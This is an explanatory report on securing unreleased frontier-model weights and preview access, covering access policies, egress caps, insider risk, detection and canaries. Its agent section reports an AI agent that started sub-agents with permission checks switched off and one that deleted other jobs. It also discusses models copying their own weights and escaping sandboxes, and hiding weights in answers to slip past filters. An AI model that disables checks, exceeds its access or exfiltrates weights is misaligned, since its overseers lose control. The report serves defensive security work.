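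1. **Users.** Fernhill names 25 people, including any subcontractors, and Larkfield approves each one. Nobody may pass on a place. A replacement needs a new approval.
2. **Sign-in.** Each person uses a hardware security key and keeps a second as a spare. Larkfield accepts no passwords and no codes by email or text message. Someone who loses both keys gets new ones after a video call with their manager and Larkfield's access team.
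3. **Devices.** Each person uses one registered laptop that Fernhill manages. Two registered test servers run automated jobs, and each has a named owner.
4. **Network.** Larkfield accepts connections only from the addresses that Fernhill has listed in advance.
5. **Models.** All 25 people may call the release candidate. Eight of them may also call the helpful-only version. The server refuses every other model, and adding one takes two Larkfield employees.
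6. **Purpose.** Every request includes the evaluation's project code. Users may send 5,000 requests a day and each test server 100,000. Fernhill may not use the access for other clients or its own products.
7. **Tokens.** A token lasts 15 minutes and works only on the device that received it. People sign in again after 10 hours. An automated job may run for 14 hours after a signed-in user starts it.
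8. **Leavers.** Fernhill removes anyone who leaves the company or the project on the same day and tells Larkfield. The two compare their lists every Monday. Subcontractors' access lapses every two weeks unless Fernhill renews it.
9. **Expiry.** All access ends at 18:00 on the sixth Friday, including running jobs. Larkfield may extend it for named people by up to five working days at a time.
10. **Lost credentials.** Fernhill phones Larkfield's security team at once, day or night. The team revokes the credential first and asks questions afterwards.

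Limiting the helpful-only version to eight people removes about two thirds of the accounts that could expose it. Fernhill might reply that all its testers need it, which could be true for a study of the model's most dangerous abilities. Larkfield should then ask which tests need it rather than insist on the limit of eight.

The two-employee rule follows the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation that security-critical changes require at least two administrators. It protects against careless mistakes as well as dishonest insiders. Larkfield therefore needs two people on call at weekends, or Fernhill may have to wait until Monday for a new checkpoint.

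The request limits are the least certain part, because limits that are too low will stop legitimate tests and limits that are too high will hardly slow anyone down. Larkfield could run a trial day with Fernhill before the evaluation to measure normal use, then set the limits at perhaps twice that level.

### Testing whether the policy works

Larkfield can check most of the policy in an afternoon, using test accounts that it creates the same way as Fernhill's. Each test should include a request that ought to succeed. For example, if an account is denied access to the helpful-only version, it should then call the release candidate and get an answer. Otherwise the denial might only mean the system was down.

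| Test | Result if the control works | How the control often fails | Sign of failure in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in with a password or an emailed code | Refused | An old recovery method is still on | A successful sign-in without a security key |
| Copy a token or key to an unknown laptop | Refused | The gateway checks the token but not the laptop's signature | One token on two devices, or a blank device field |
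| Connect from a home network | Refused | The allowlist covers the website but not the API | An accepted request from an unlisted address |
| Call the helpful-only version from an account cleared only for the release candidate | Refused, with the same message as for an invented name | The menu hides the model but the server doesn't check, or a nickname leads to it | An answer from a model that isn't on the account's list |
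| Call the release candidate with an ordinary customer's key | Refused | Staff granted permission early, ready for launch | A customer account with traffic to an unreleased model |
| Leave out the project code, or use another project's | Refused | The gateway records the code but doesn't check it | Accepted requests with a blank or wrong code |
| Remove a test user, then use that person's saved key | Refused within 15 minutes | Closing the login leaves the key alive | Requests from a key whose owner is no longer on the list |
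| Set an account's end date to a time during a running job | The job stops | Expiry blocks new sign-ins but not open sessions | Requests later than the end date |
| Connect to the model's server without going through the gateway | No connection | An engineer left a shortcut open for repairs | More requests at the model's server than at the gateway |
| Add a model to an account with only one employee's approval | The change doesn't take effect | Both approvers use the same administrator account, or an emergency override is still on | A change with one approver, or the same person twice |
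| Report a leaked test key to Larkfield's public security address | Revoked within an hour | The report waits in a bounty queue or one employee's inbox | Use of the key after the time of the report |

For these signs to show up in the logs, each entry should include the account, device, network address, key, project code, time and the model that answered. If the system records only the model name in the request, a nickname could send the request to the wrong model and the logs would not show it.

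Some failures won't appear in the logs. If a tester lends a colleague both the laptop and the security key, or reads the model's answers aloud to someone nearby, every check passes and the log entries look normal.

Larkfield should run the tests before Fernhill's first day and after every change to the gateway, the menu or the entitlement list, since an update can undo a control that used to work. It should repeat the expiry and saved-key tests on the evening of the sixth Friday, this time with Fernhill's real accounts. Fernhill's testers can help by trying to send a prompt at 18:01.

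## Protecting the weights and internal systems

The checks at Larkfield's gateway apply only to people who send prompts, so they can't stop someone from copying the weights from the machines behind it. Larkfield has to protect the weights separately, along with the documents, chats and internal tools that show how it built the model.

### Where the weights are readable

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers encrypt weights in storage and while they move between machines. But a machine that trains or runs the model has to hold the weights unencrypted in its memory, because ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers. An attacker who controls that machine therefore doesn't need to break the encryption.

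Copies of a model's weights build up during development. The training cluster holds the current version and regularly saves checkpoints to storage, where any program with the right key can open them. Inference servers, which run the model to answer prompts, load the weights too. Researchers may copy a version to their own machines for an experiment and forget to delete it.

Cloud companies may also hold copies of a model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and any platform that runs a model itself needs the weights. An unreleased model is usually stored in fewer places, but the number of copies grows just before launch, when the developer has to load it onto all the servers that will run it for customers.

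RAND's 2024 report on securing weights recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Larkfield could keep the weights in one central store. Machines would load them from there straight into memory and clear them when a job ends. Anthropic has a related control that blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its protected area.

This makes researchers wait longer for their computing jobs to start. If the lab also deletes all its old checkpoints, researchers can't go back to find out when a dangerous ability first appeared. The lab could instead delete nine in ten and keep the rest encrypted and offline, which would still let researchers find out roughly when the ability appeared.

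RAND also recommends hardening the interfaces through which staff use a model. Researchers who study its internals rarely need a copy of the weights. A narrow service can run a prompt, return the activations from one part of the model or retrain the model on a given dataset, without offering any way to download the weights. However, new research often needs an operation that the service doesn't have yet, which someone must first build and review.

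### RAND's nine kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories. The table matches them to the ten controls that Anthropic named in its February 2026 risk report, which has one of the most detailed public lists of such controls. The matching is approximate because Anthropic sorts attacks differently.

| RAND's category | What the attacker does | Closest controls on Anthropic's list |
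|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploits a software flaw to run their own program | Approved-software list |
| Compromising credentials | Tricks staff into giving up a login, or finds an exposed one | Hardware keys; approved devices; hourly sign-in; approved network locations |
| Undermining access control | Attacks the system that grants permissions | Two-person approval, in part |
| Bypassing the security system | Finds a wrong setting or a less protected copy | Limits on cloud storage |
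| AI-specific attacks | Exploits machine-learning software, or reconstructs the model from its answers | None specific |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Eavesdrops on equipment or crosses into an isolated network | Separation of networks |
| Physical access | Enters a building and copies or removes equipment | None specific |
| Supply chain | Tampers with software, hardware or services that the developer buys | Approved-software list, in part |
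| Human intelligence | Bribes, threatens or plants an employee | Two-person approval |

Anthropic's other two controls, egress limits and central monitoring, help against any attack that moves weights over the network. None of the ten controls is specifically for securing buildings, although Anthropic lists physical attacks among its six main categories of attack. Anthropic calls these its "notable" controls, so it may have others it hasn't published.

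### Stolen staff accounts

Stealing an employee's login is usually easier than breaking into a data centre. Hardware keys stop most phishing attacks that use fake login pages. Anthropic also allows only approved, company-managed devices to sign in to systems that contain weights. If a thief steals a login token, the servers reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so the token should be useless on the thief's computer.

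Cloud accounts with special privileges have to sign in again every hour. This does little to prevent model theft unless the rate of outgoing data is also limited, because an hour is otherwise long enough to steal a model. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 4.5 terabytes in an hour, but a limit of 1 megabit per second would reduce that to 450 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

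Separate networks help when an attacker first breaks into a less important system. A researcher might read email on one system and work with weights on another, with no direct connection between them. This is irritating because people constantly need to move code, charts and error messages between the two. If the approved way to do this is too slow, someone will probably bypass it.

An intrusion at OpenAI shows that separating model systems from other internal systems can protect the models, but not the technical details employees discuss elsewhere. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system, a case that *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites as an early security lapse. The New York Times, which made the intrusion public in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach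 the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

As far as anyone has reported, some know-how was exposed but the weights were not. Limiting discussion of each project to the people working on it would have reduced the loss. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted such a policy, known as "information tenting", which required staff to check that a colleague was on the same project before discussing it. This protects secrets, but researchers learn a lot from colleagues on other projects, and the policy limits that.

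### Employees who copy what they can already use

Insiders already have logins, so the usual safeguard for weights is two-person approval, in which a second employee has to agree before anyone gets access.

Suppose 100 people at Larkfield can copy the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of agreeing to steal them for someone else. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Cutting the group to 10 people would lower the chance to 1%. If Larkfield instead kept all 100 and required two-person approval, a theft would need two dishonest people, and the chance of having two or more is about 0.5%.

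That last figure holds only if honest colleagues refuse every bad request. If they approve 30% without checking properly, the risk goes back up to about 3%. Larkfield would do better to shrink the group first, so that requests are rare enough for approvers to read them. The approver should also come from another team, in line with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to divide sensitive tasks between teams. Waiting for approval will delay work, especially when a training run crashes at night and the only other approver is asleep.

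Anthropic uses two-person approval, but it does not promise to stop theft by insiders who have access to systems that process weights. This position is reasonable, if uncomfortable, because two-person approval makes such theft harder but not unlikely enough for Anthropic to make that promise.

The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI developer involved technical documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates them and the network cards that connect them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Justice Department.

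Two-person approval would have been hard to apply here because engineers need to read documents like these all day. An egress limit strict enough to protect weights would also have done little. At 40 kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take 289 days to transfer, but a hundred megabytes of documents would take only 42 minutes. Narrower access to documents and blocks on uploads to personal accounts would have been more useful.

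Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made it look as though Ding was at work. If a door requires only a badge, the entry record can't show who used it, which is also the problem with shared logins.

### Software, hardware and model files from suppliers

An approved-software list allows only the programs on it to run on a device. The computer checks each program's digital fingerprint or its maker's signature before opening it, and blocks any program that doesn't match the list. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that RAND asks for this only at Security Level 4 (SL4). Anthropic's use of such a list is therefore ahead of its overall security level.

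Such a list works much better against ordinary malware than against a poisoned code library. Researchers write new programs every day in languages such as Python, and the list may check only the Python interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. A malicious library like the LiteLLM versions in the Mercor breach could therefore run inside an approved program.

A lab can guard against malicious code in software libraries by keeping its own copies. Machines download only from an internal store, and the lab records a fingerprint of each version and waits several days before adding new versions to the store. The delay means researchers can't use a new feature on the day it comes out. Urgent security fixes need a faster path, which somebody has to staff, and attackers may try to pass off malicious code as a fix.

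AI developers also download public models and datasets. Model files in some older formats can run code when opened, while newer formats store only the weights and their layout. Refusing the older formats takes little work beyond converting a few files. Chips and their built-in software are much harder to check, and a small lab mostly has to trust the manufacturer.

Changes from inside the company need checking too. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview said that people review code before it enters the shared codebase, and that a Claude model checks for security flaws and for changes that don't do what their author says. Where it can, Anthropic also runs automated tests on the effects of these changes. For example, if two machines shouldn't be able to exchange network traffic, a test tries to send some between them. Automated testing is one of the less disruptive safeguards,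 because researchers notice it only when something is wrong.

### Cloud hosts and people in the building

On 24 October 2026, attackers breached the AI infrastructure company Fireworks through its cloud host, which they had hit a day earlier. They ran their own program on Fireworks' machines and obtained internal data, payment records, datasets and other AI-related data. It was the company's second breach that month. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group took account and billing information and credentials that give people or programs access to other systems, Greig reported.

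Fireworks has not reported a theft of weights. One customer, the workspace company Notion, had used Fireworks partly to run models whose weights are public, so stealing those would have been pointless. A customer's privately retrained model would have been worth more to a thief. Notion first heard of the breach on 2 November, nine days after the attackers reached the machines. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it had stored there.

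A developer can't repair its host's computers or choose its host's staff, but it can keep the encryption keys itself, deny the host's administrators access to running jobs, and ask for an independent audit before moving any weights there. Each measure excludes some providers or delays their use, which is a serious drawback when computing power is scarce. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds capacity at providers whose security is not equally mature, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary for security specialists.

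Someone inside the building could carry out a terabyte of data on a memory card the size of a fingernail. To guard against this, data centres can disable the ports on servers, search people at the exit, keep cameras on the racks and destroy failed drives on site. These measures make every repair slower, and the lab can't return a broken drive to its manufacturer for a refund.

### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

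Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted weights in memory. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a secure enclave. To get the key, it sends the developer's key server a fingerprint of the software it is running, signed with a secret built into the chip. The server compares the fingerprint with an approved list and withholds the key if an attacker or the host's administrator has changed the software.

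In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked this fourth in importance among areas where AI security needs progress, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Their inclusion on the list suggests that neither is routine yet.

These protections would hinder researchers most during training. Encryption slows the traffic between chips, and engineers can't easily look inside a job that has gone wrong. Every change to the software also needs a new approved fingerprint, which would be difficult for a team that changes its code several times a day. Code on inference servers changes less often, so a lab should probably start with those servers, and with servers in other companies' buildings.

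Protected hardware also has limits. Approved software still passes the fingerprint check even if it has a flaw that lets an attacker make it send out the weights. Physical access is also a danger. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected processors using cheap equipment attached to the server's memory.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

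An egress limit slows any theft over the network, however the attacker reached the weights. Transferring one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

The developer can't set the cap as low as it likes, because the model's answers have to leave too. If a token takes 4 bytes and the service produces *r* tokens per second at its busiest, the cap must be at least 4*r* bytes per second. An attacker who used all of it could take *W* bytes of weights in:

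*W* ÷ 4*r* seconds

A large public service that produces a million tokens per second needs an outbound data cap of 4 megabytes per second, at which an attacker could copy out a terabyte of weights in 2.9 days. A preview that produces 10,000 tokens per second needs a cap of only 40 kilobytes per second, at which copying the same weights would take 289 days.

A small preview is therefore much easier to protect than a popular product if it has its own network boundary. If Larkfield ran the preview behind the same connection as its public models, the cap would have to suit the public models, and the preview would lose this advantage.

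Deeper access also reduces the advantage. If evaluators also receive the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, at 8 bytes each, every token takes 164 bytes and the 289 days fall to about 7. Larkfield could offer the probabilities on a small share of requests, or put the evaluators who need them on a separate connection.

A thief can also compress the weights before copying them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. A thief can compress them more than a developer normally would, because the stolen copy doesn't have to be quick to unpack.

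| What the attacker does | Large service, 1 million tokens per second | Preview, 10,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the weights uncompressed | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| Compresses them 16 times | 4.3 hours | 18 days |
| Compresses them 100 times | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| Compresses them 100 times and uses 5% of the cap | 14 hours | 58 days |

In the first three rows the attacker uses the whole cap, so customers get no answers and staff would soon notice. The last row is more realistic for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Larkfield's preview lasts eight weeks, or 56 days, so in that case the cap would only just stop the attacker from finishing before the preview ends. The 5% is a guess, and an attacker who could take 10% unnoticed would finish in 29 days.

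The cap has to cover the whole network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at once. A limit on each server might never trigger, even though together the servers had leaked the full model.

Where the limit is enforced also matters. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limits in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for limits in hardware. An attacker who takes over the network's controls might be able to raise a limit set there. If the cable or the device at the end of it can't carry more data, the attacker would have to go to the building and replace it. A hardware limit would also slow the lab's own transfers, such as moving a new checkpoint to another data centre. The lab would need a separate fast connection for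 these, which it should keep closed the rest of the time.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A patient attacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for instance by choosing between words that fit equally well. Each choice carries a little information, and an accomplice who receives the answers can reassemble the pieces. The text looks normal and the traffic stays under the cap. Simple filters catch long strings of numbers or odd text, but Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable attacker to get past both kinds of filter.

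Their own method checks a model's output by repeating the calculation that produced it. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An isolated verification server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick almost exactly the same tokens, so it can check whether each token in the original output was a plausible result. Small differences are normal because chips don't always round numbers in the same way. To avoid risking detection, an attacker can hide data only within those differences.

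The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. That makes theft at least 200 times slower. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

Compression undoes much of this. A thief who makes the weights 100 times smaller would need about two days at that service. The preview is better protected because its cap is much lower. With 100-fold compression and the same 200-fold slowdown, stealing its weights would take about 579 days, and the preview would end long before then. These figures assume that the method works as well on a frontier model as on a model with 30 billion parameters, which nobody appears to have shown publicly.

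Checking every answer would take roughly a tenth to a third as much computing as generating it, because the verification server can process a whole answer at once, typically 3 to 10 times faster than the model wrote it. Checking also helps researchers find bugs. A mathematical proof that the right model produced the answer would be stronger, but generating one for a model the size of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

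The method fails if the attacker controls the verification server too. It also can't help if the model reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the second machine would produce the same answer. Research continues, for instance in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026). Anytime-valid statistical tests stay reliable however often someone checks the results, which would suit a service that runs all day.

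### What developers say they have in place

Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its February and April 2026 reports, and the August list appears to match them. It had already described some of these controls in May 2025, including egress limits, two-person authorisation and control over the software on staff devices.

None of these accounts gives the size of the egress cap, so outsiders can't work out how long it would delay the theft of a Claude model's weights. There is a good reason to omit it, since a thief who knew the cap would know how slowly to transfer data to stay under it. But limits of 1 megabit per second and 10 gigabits per second would both count as egress caps, and the higher one would be almost useless.

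According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic also removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version, without identifying which six. The February and April lists each marked only one such removal, for the two-person approval control. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since then, or it may have become more careful about publishing them.

Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who exploit newly discovered flaws. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its own security gap as normal and can't know everything its rivals do, but nothing public contradicts the claim. It also expects theft to become more tempting, because stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways.

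OpenAI has published less detail on its current controls. In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, it said that access to storage with sensitive weights needed approval from more than one person, and that research machines could connect only to specified internet addresses. The post covers the same kinds of control but is now more than two years old. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's for models with certain abilities, but this sets a target rather than listing existing controls.

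All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which recommends measures including encryption, least privilege and staff monitoring. The recommendations don't show which of these measures each company uses. A partner or government that needs to know should ask each developer for the cap, the number of copies and the number of people with access, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

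### AI agents with staff permissions

A developer also has to limit what its own AI agents can access. Axios reported that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. An agent that runs under an employee's account can usually read and change whatever the employee can, and it works much faster.

An outsider might hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic makes a fairly good argument that this is hard to do reliably. Criminals could already make money by hijacking agents for free computing, and no large operation of that kind is known. The argument is weaker for the theft of weights, because a state that wants a particular model might need to succeed only once.

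The model may also cause harm without an outsider's help. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that an internal model could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy its weights out of the company. OpenAI found in 2026 that its research agents had reached internal secrets. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, which increased the risk of exposing data. It added that a model that capable might escape from the isolated environments used for training and tests if their settings were wrong.

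A developer can treat AI agents much like contractors. Each agent gets its own account, which can access the files it needs for its task but not the stored weights. It runs in an isolated environment whose boundaries staff test regularly, and a person has to approve any action that can't be undone. No agent should count as the second person in a two-person approval, since one attacker might control both it and the agent making the request.

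These limits make agents less useful. A researcher who has to approve every command will soon approve commands without reading them, or turn the checks off. Larkfield could let an agent do anything inside an isolated copy of a project and require approval only when its work leaves that copy. This needs more computing and storage, but it interrupts people less often.

Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which several gaps combined. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents. It has since added controls that would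 very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Staff discovered the agents only because jobs had disappeared, and might not have noticed an agent that had copied files instead.

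## Detecting unauthorised use and responding to it

An intruder who only sends prompts doesn't delete anything or slow anything down, so staff are unlikely to notice by accident. Outsiders had been using Mythos for two weeks before their access became public knowledge. To detect intruders sooner, a developer has to record every call to the model and decide in advance which records to treat as suspicious.

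### What to record for each call

At Larkfield, the fictional lab, the gateway already logs the account, device, network address, key, project code, time and the model that answered. For detection, it should also log the model the request named, whether the gateway allowed the call, how much text went in and out, and which software sent the request. It should log refused requests too, because someone guessing model names will produce a run of refusals that a log of successful calls would miss.

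The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes rules for detecting stolen keys to Amazon's AI service by checking for unfamiliar network addresses, unusual hours and unexpected software, such as a general-purpose web tool instead of Amazon's own software kit. Unexpected software is a weak sign of a stolen key at Fernhill, the outside evaluator, because testers there write their own scripts with general-purpose web tools.

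Storing logs costs little, so if Larkfield decides to limit what it keeps, the reason should be privacy. Fernhill's 25 testers and two test servers can send at most 325,000 requests a day. At 500 bytes per entry, six weeks of logs take up less than 7 gigabytes. Adding the full text of prompts and answers, at perhaps 8 kilobytes per request, brings the total to under 120 gigabytes.

Logs also need to be kept for months. Anthropic discovered the Irregular incidents about three months after the earliest of them, when 30-day logs would no longer have covered the first one. The logs should be stored on a separate system where the gateway's administrators can't edit them, because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account will probably try to erase them.

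### Five signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | How Larkfield would find it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a model the account isn't entitled to | Compare each request with the account's list | An old script or a typing mistake |
| One account in two places | Look for sign-ins too far apart for the time between them, or one token on two devices | A company network that routes traffic through another country |
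| Use outside the evaluation's purpose | Sort prompts by topic and compare them with the test plan | A tester following up a surprising result |
| Large, systematic querying | Count requests and look for near-identical prompts across accounts | An automated benchmark |
| Talk of the model on forums that hunt for leaks | Search for its name and code names | A name that somebody found in public code, or made up |

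Forum posts can reveal an intrusion that triggered no internal alert. A screenshot is particularly useful because, if Larkfield stores the model's answers, staff can search those answers for a sentence from the screenshot and find the account that received it. But the Discord channel whose members used Mythos was private, so a search of public forums would probably not have found it. In such cases the developer depends on a tip-off.

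### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a preview has 2,000 users, and five of them are intruders with stolen logins. A detector scores how each user behaves. It catches 90% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which sounds good. The expected numbers of alerts are:

Real: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

False: 1,995 × 0.01 ≈ 20

So Larkfield gets about 24 alerts, of which 18% are real. An analyst who investigates five of them has about a 36% chance of finding no intruder, and may start closing the rest without much thought.

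False alarms outnumber real alerts because honest users outnumber intruders by 399 to one. Catching 100% of intruders instead of 90% would raise the share of real alerts only slightly, to 20%. To make half the alerts real, Larkfield would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.23%.

Running the detector every day makes this worse. If it flagged a new 1% each day, an eight-week preview would produce more than 1,100 false alarms. In practice, the same heavy users would probably trigger it repeatedly, and the team would learn to recognise them. Exempting them would be a mistake, though, because a thief who stole one of their accounts could then do almost anything unnoticed.

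Larkfield could require two detectors to agree before flagging a user. If both had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, they would flag about four intruders and, on average, 0.2 honest users. In practice, more honest users would be flagged than that, because the mistakes are related. A tester who runs a big, unusual test at midnight will stand out on both a detector that counts requests and one that checks working hours.

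Fernhill has only 25 testers, so the same detector would raise a false alarm about once in every four runs. Most alerts would still be false, but there would be few enough for someone at Larkfield to phone the tester about each one.

### Why a refused model is a better clue

An entitlement check compares each request with a list of the models the user is allowed to use, whereas a behavioural score relies on a guess about what normal use looks like. Honest users seldom ask for a model that isn't on their list. Suppose that in one week two of the 1,995 honest users do so through an old script, and three of the five intruders do so while exploring. The check then raises five alerts, of which three are real. These numbers are invented, but honest mistakes would have to rise to about 14 before the share of false alerts matched the behavioural detector's.

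The gateway also refuses the request when it raises the alert, so it matters less if nobody reads the alert until morning. A behavioural detector usually has nothing to score until the intruder has used the model for a while.

An intruder who uses only the models that the stolen account is allowed to use will never trigger an entitlement alert. Overly broad permissions can also prevent an alert, and they are one possible explanation for the Mythos case. Larkfield therefore needs behavioural scoring as well. An entitlement alert could wake the person on call, while behavioural scores could go on a list to be reviewed the next working day.

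If the gateway fails to check entitlements, it won't raise alerts about them either, so a separate program should compare the models that responded to each account's requests with the security team's own copy of the approved list at least once a night. Any mismatch means the gateway allowed a request it should have refused.

### Credentials planted as bait

A canary is a planted credential, address or file that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any use of it signals an intrusion. This avoids much of the base-rate problem.

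The best recent evidence that canaries work comes from the industrial security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company's researchers planted them in about two million prompts to AI services. Every prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Dragos could see whenever someone tried one of the keys.

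Between July and November 2026, the canaries exposed attackers inside three companies that run AI models for customers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains how canaries helped trace the largest breach. Dragos had put each of a couple of hundred keys into exactly one request to one provider, so a stolen key identified the provider and the time of the theft. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it entered the provider's system. Two of the breaches also appeared to have the same culprit, who used secrets from both companies on a single rented server.

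Links were harder to interpret than keys. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those that customers had marked as not to be collected or kept. That could be theft, carelessness or an automatic security scan. The Chinese developer MiniMax later said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). Dragos has not said whether MiniMax is the lab it meant. In another case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes, which is hard to attribute to a scanner.

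Dragos sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise breaches, but the findings led OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, to drop three of its suppliers. The study can't show how common such breaches are, because a thief who reads a prompt but never tries the key triggers no alert. It also looked at prompts to commercial services and involved no pre-release models.

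Larkfield could still use the method by leaving a different fake key in the folder it shares with each vendor and storing a worthless file labelled as weights next to the real ones. It could also add a decoy to its list of models, with a name that follows the same pattern as the real ones. Someone guessing names from that pattern might try the decoy, but not if their first guess happened to be a real model's name.

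Larkfield's own security scans will set off the canaries unless somebody excludes those scans, and canaries work only if few people know where they are. Someone also has to be on call to respond to alerts, because thieves can act quickly. In the Dragos study, they tested some keys within hours and used them to look for more credentials.

### Marks that identify a partner

Mistral had hidden a watermark in the model that leaked as "miqu". Marks can also help trace leaked documents or model answers. Larkfield could send each partner a slightly different version of a technical document, with a changed example or a reordered list, and compare any leaked copy with its records.

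To mark an answer statistically, the server uses a partner's secret key at each word to divide the possible next words into two halves, and slightly favours one half. Suppose that 60% of the words in a marked answer come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in ordinary text. No reader would notice the difference, but anyone with the key could measure it by counting the words from the favoured half.

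Counting matches reliably identifies the source only if the text is long enough. Suppose 200 organisations each have their own key and Larkfield finds a leaked answer of 200 words, of which 120 match one partner's key. The chance that any given innocent key would match that well is only about 0.3%, but the chance that at least one of 199 innocent keys would is about 43%, so Larkfield could easily accuse the wrong partner. With 600 matches in 1,000 words, the chance of such a coincidence is negligible.

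Rewriting the text weakens the mark, and code is harder to mark because it leaves less freedom to choose between words. Evaluators might also object that they are testing a slightly altered model. If Larkfield stores full answers, searching the logs is simpler and identifies the account as well as the organisation. Marks are more useful when Larkfield has agreed not to keep the answers a partner receives.

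A mark shows which partner's copy leaked, but that partner may be the victim of a theft. Larkfield should therefore start by asking the partner for help, rather than ending the contract.

### What 24,000 false accounts imply for a small preview

Some intruders want a model's answers in bulk for distillation, which means training another model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that together used about 24,000 false accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

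The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily send, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many variations of one prompt. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests to hide it. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

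Anthropic's logs are good evidence for the number of exchanges. Outsiders have less reason to rely on its account of who was responsible, because it published its conclusions without the underlying data and argued for export controls in the same post, though three US agencies issued a similar warning in September. None of this shows how much the answers improved the other companies' models.

Larkfield approves each user in its small preview, so an attacker cannot open thousands of accounts and has to use a few stolen ones. Fernhill's policy limits a tester's account to 5,000 requests a day, so one account would need 30 days to reach the volume that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. A test server, which is allowed 100,000 a day, would need two days. Over six weeks, a single server could send about 4 million requests, more than Moonshot's whole campaign. Larkfield should therefore watch the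 two servers much more closely than the 25 people.

An evaluator's work looks a lot like distillation. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as typical signs of distillation, and a benchmark has both. Fernhill could send Larkfield a schedule of its automated runs, with the number of prompts in each. If Tuesday's run should have 40,000 prompts and the server sends 70,000, somebody needs to explain the other 30,000. Larkfield can make this comparison without reading the prompts.

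Distillers seem to be most interested in the newest models. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also found that security research programmes were among the routes people most often exploited to set up false accounts, and it has tightened its checks on applicants. A developer that takes applications for a cybersecurity preview should expect some of them to come from distillers.

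### Reading partners' prompts

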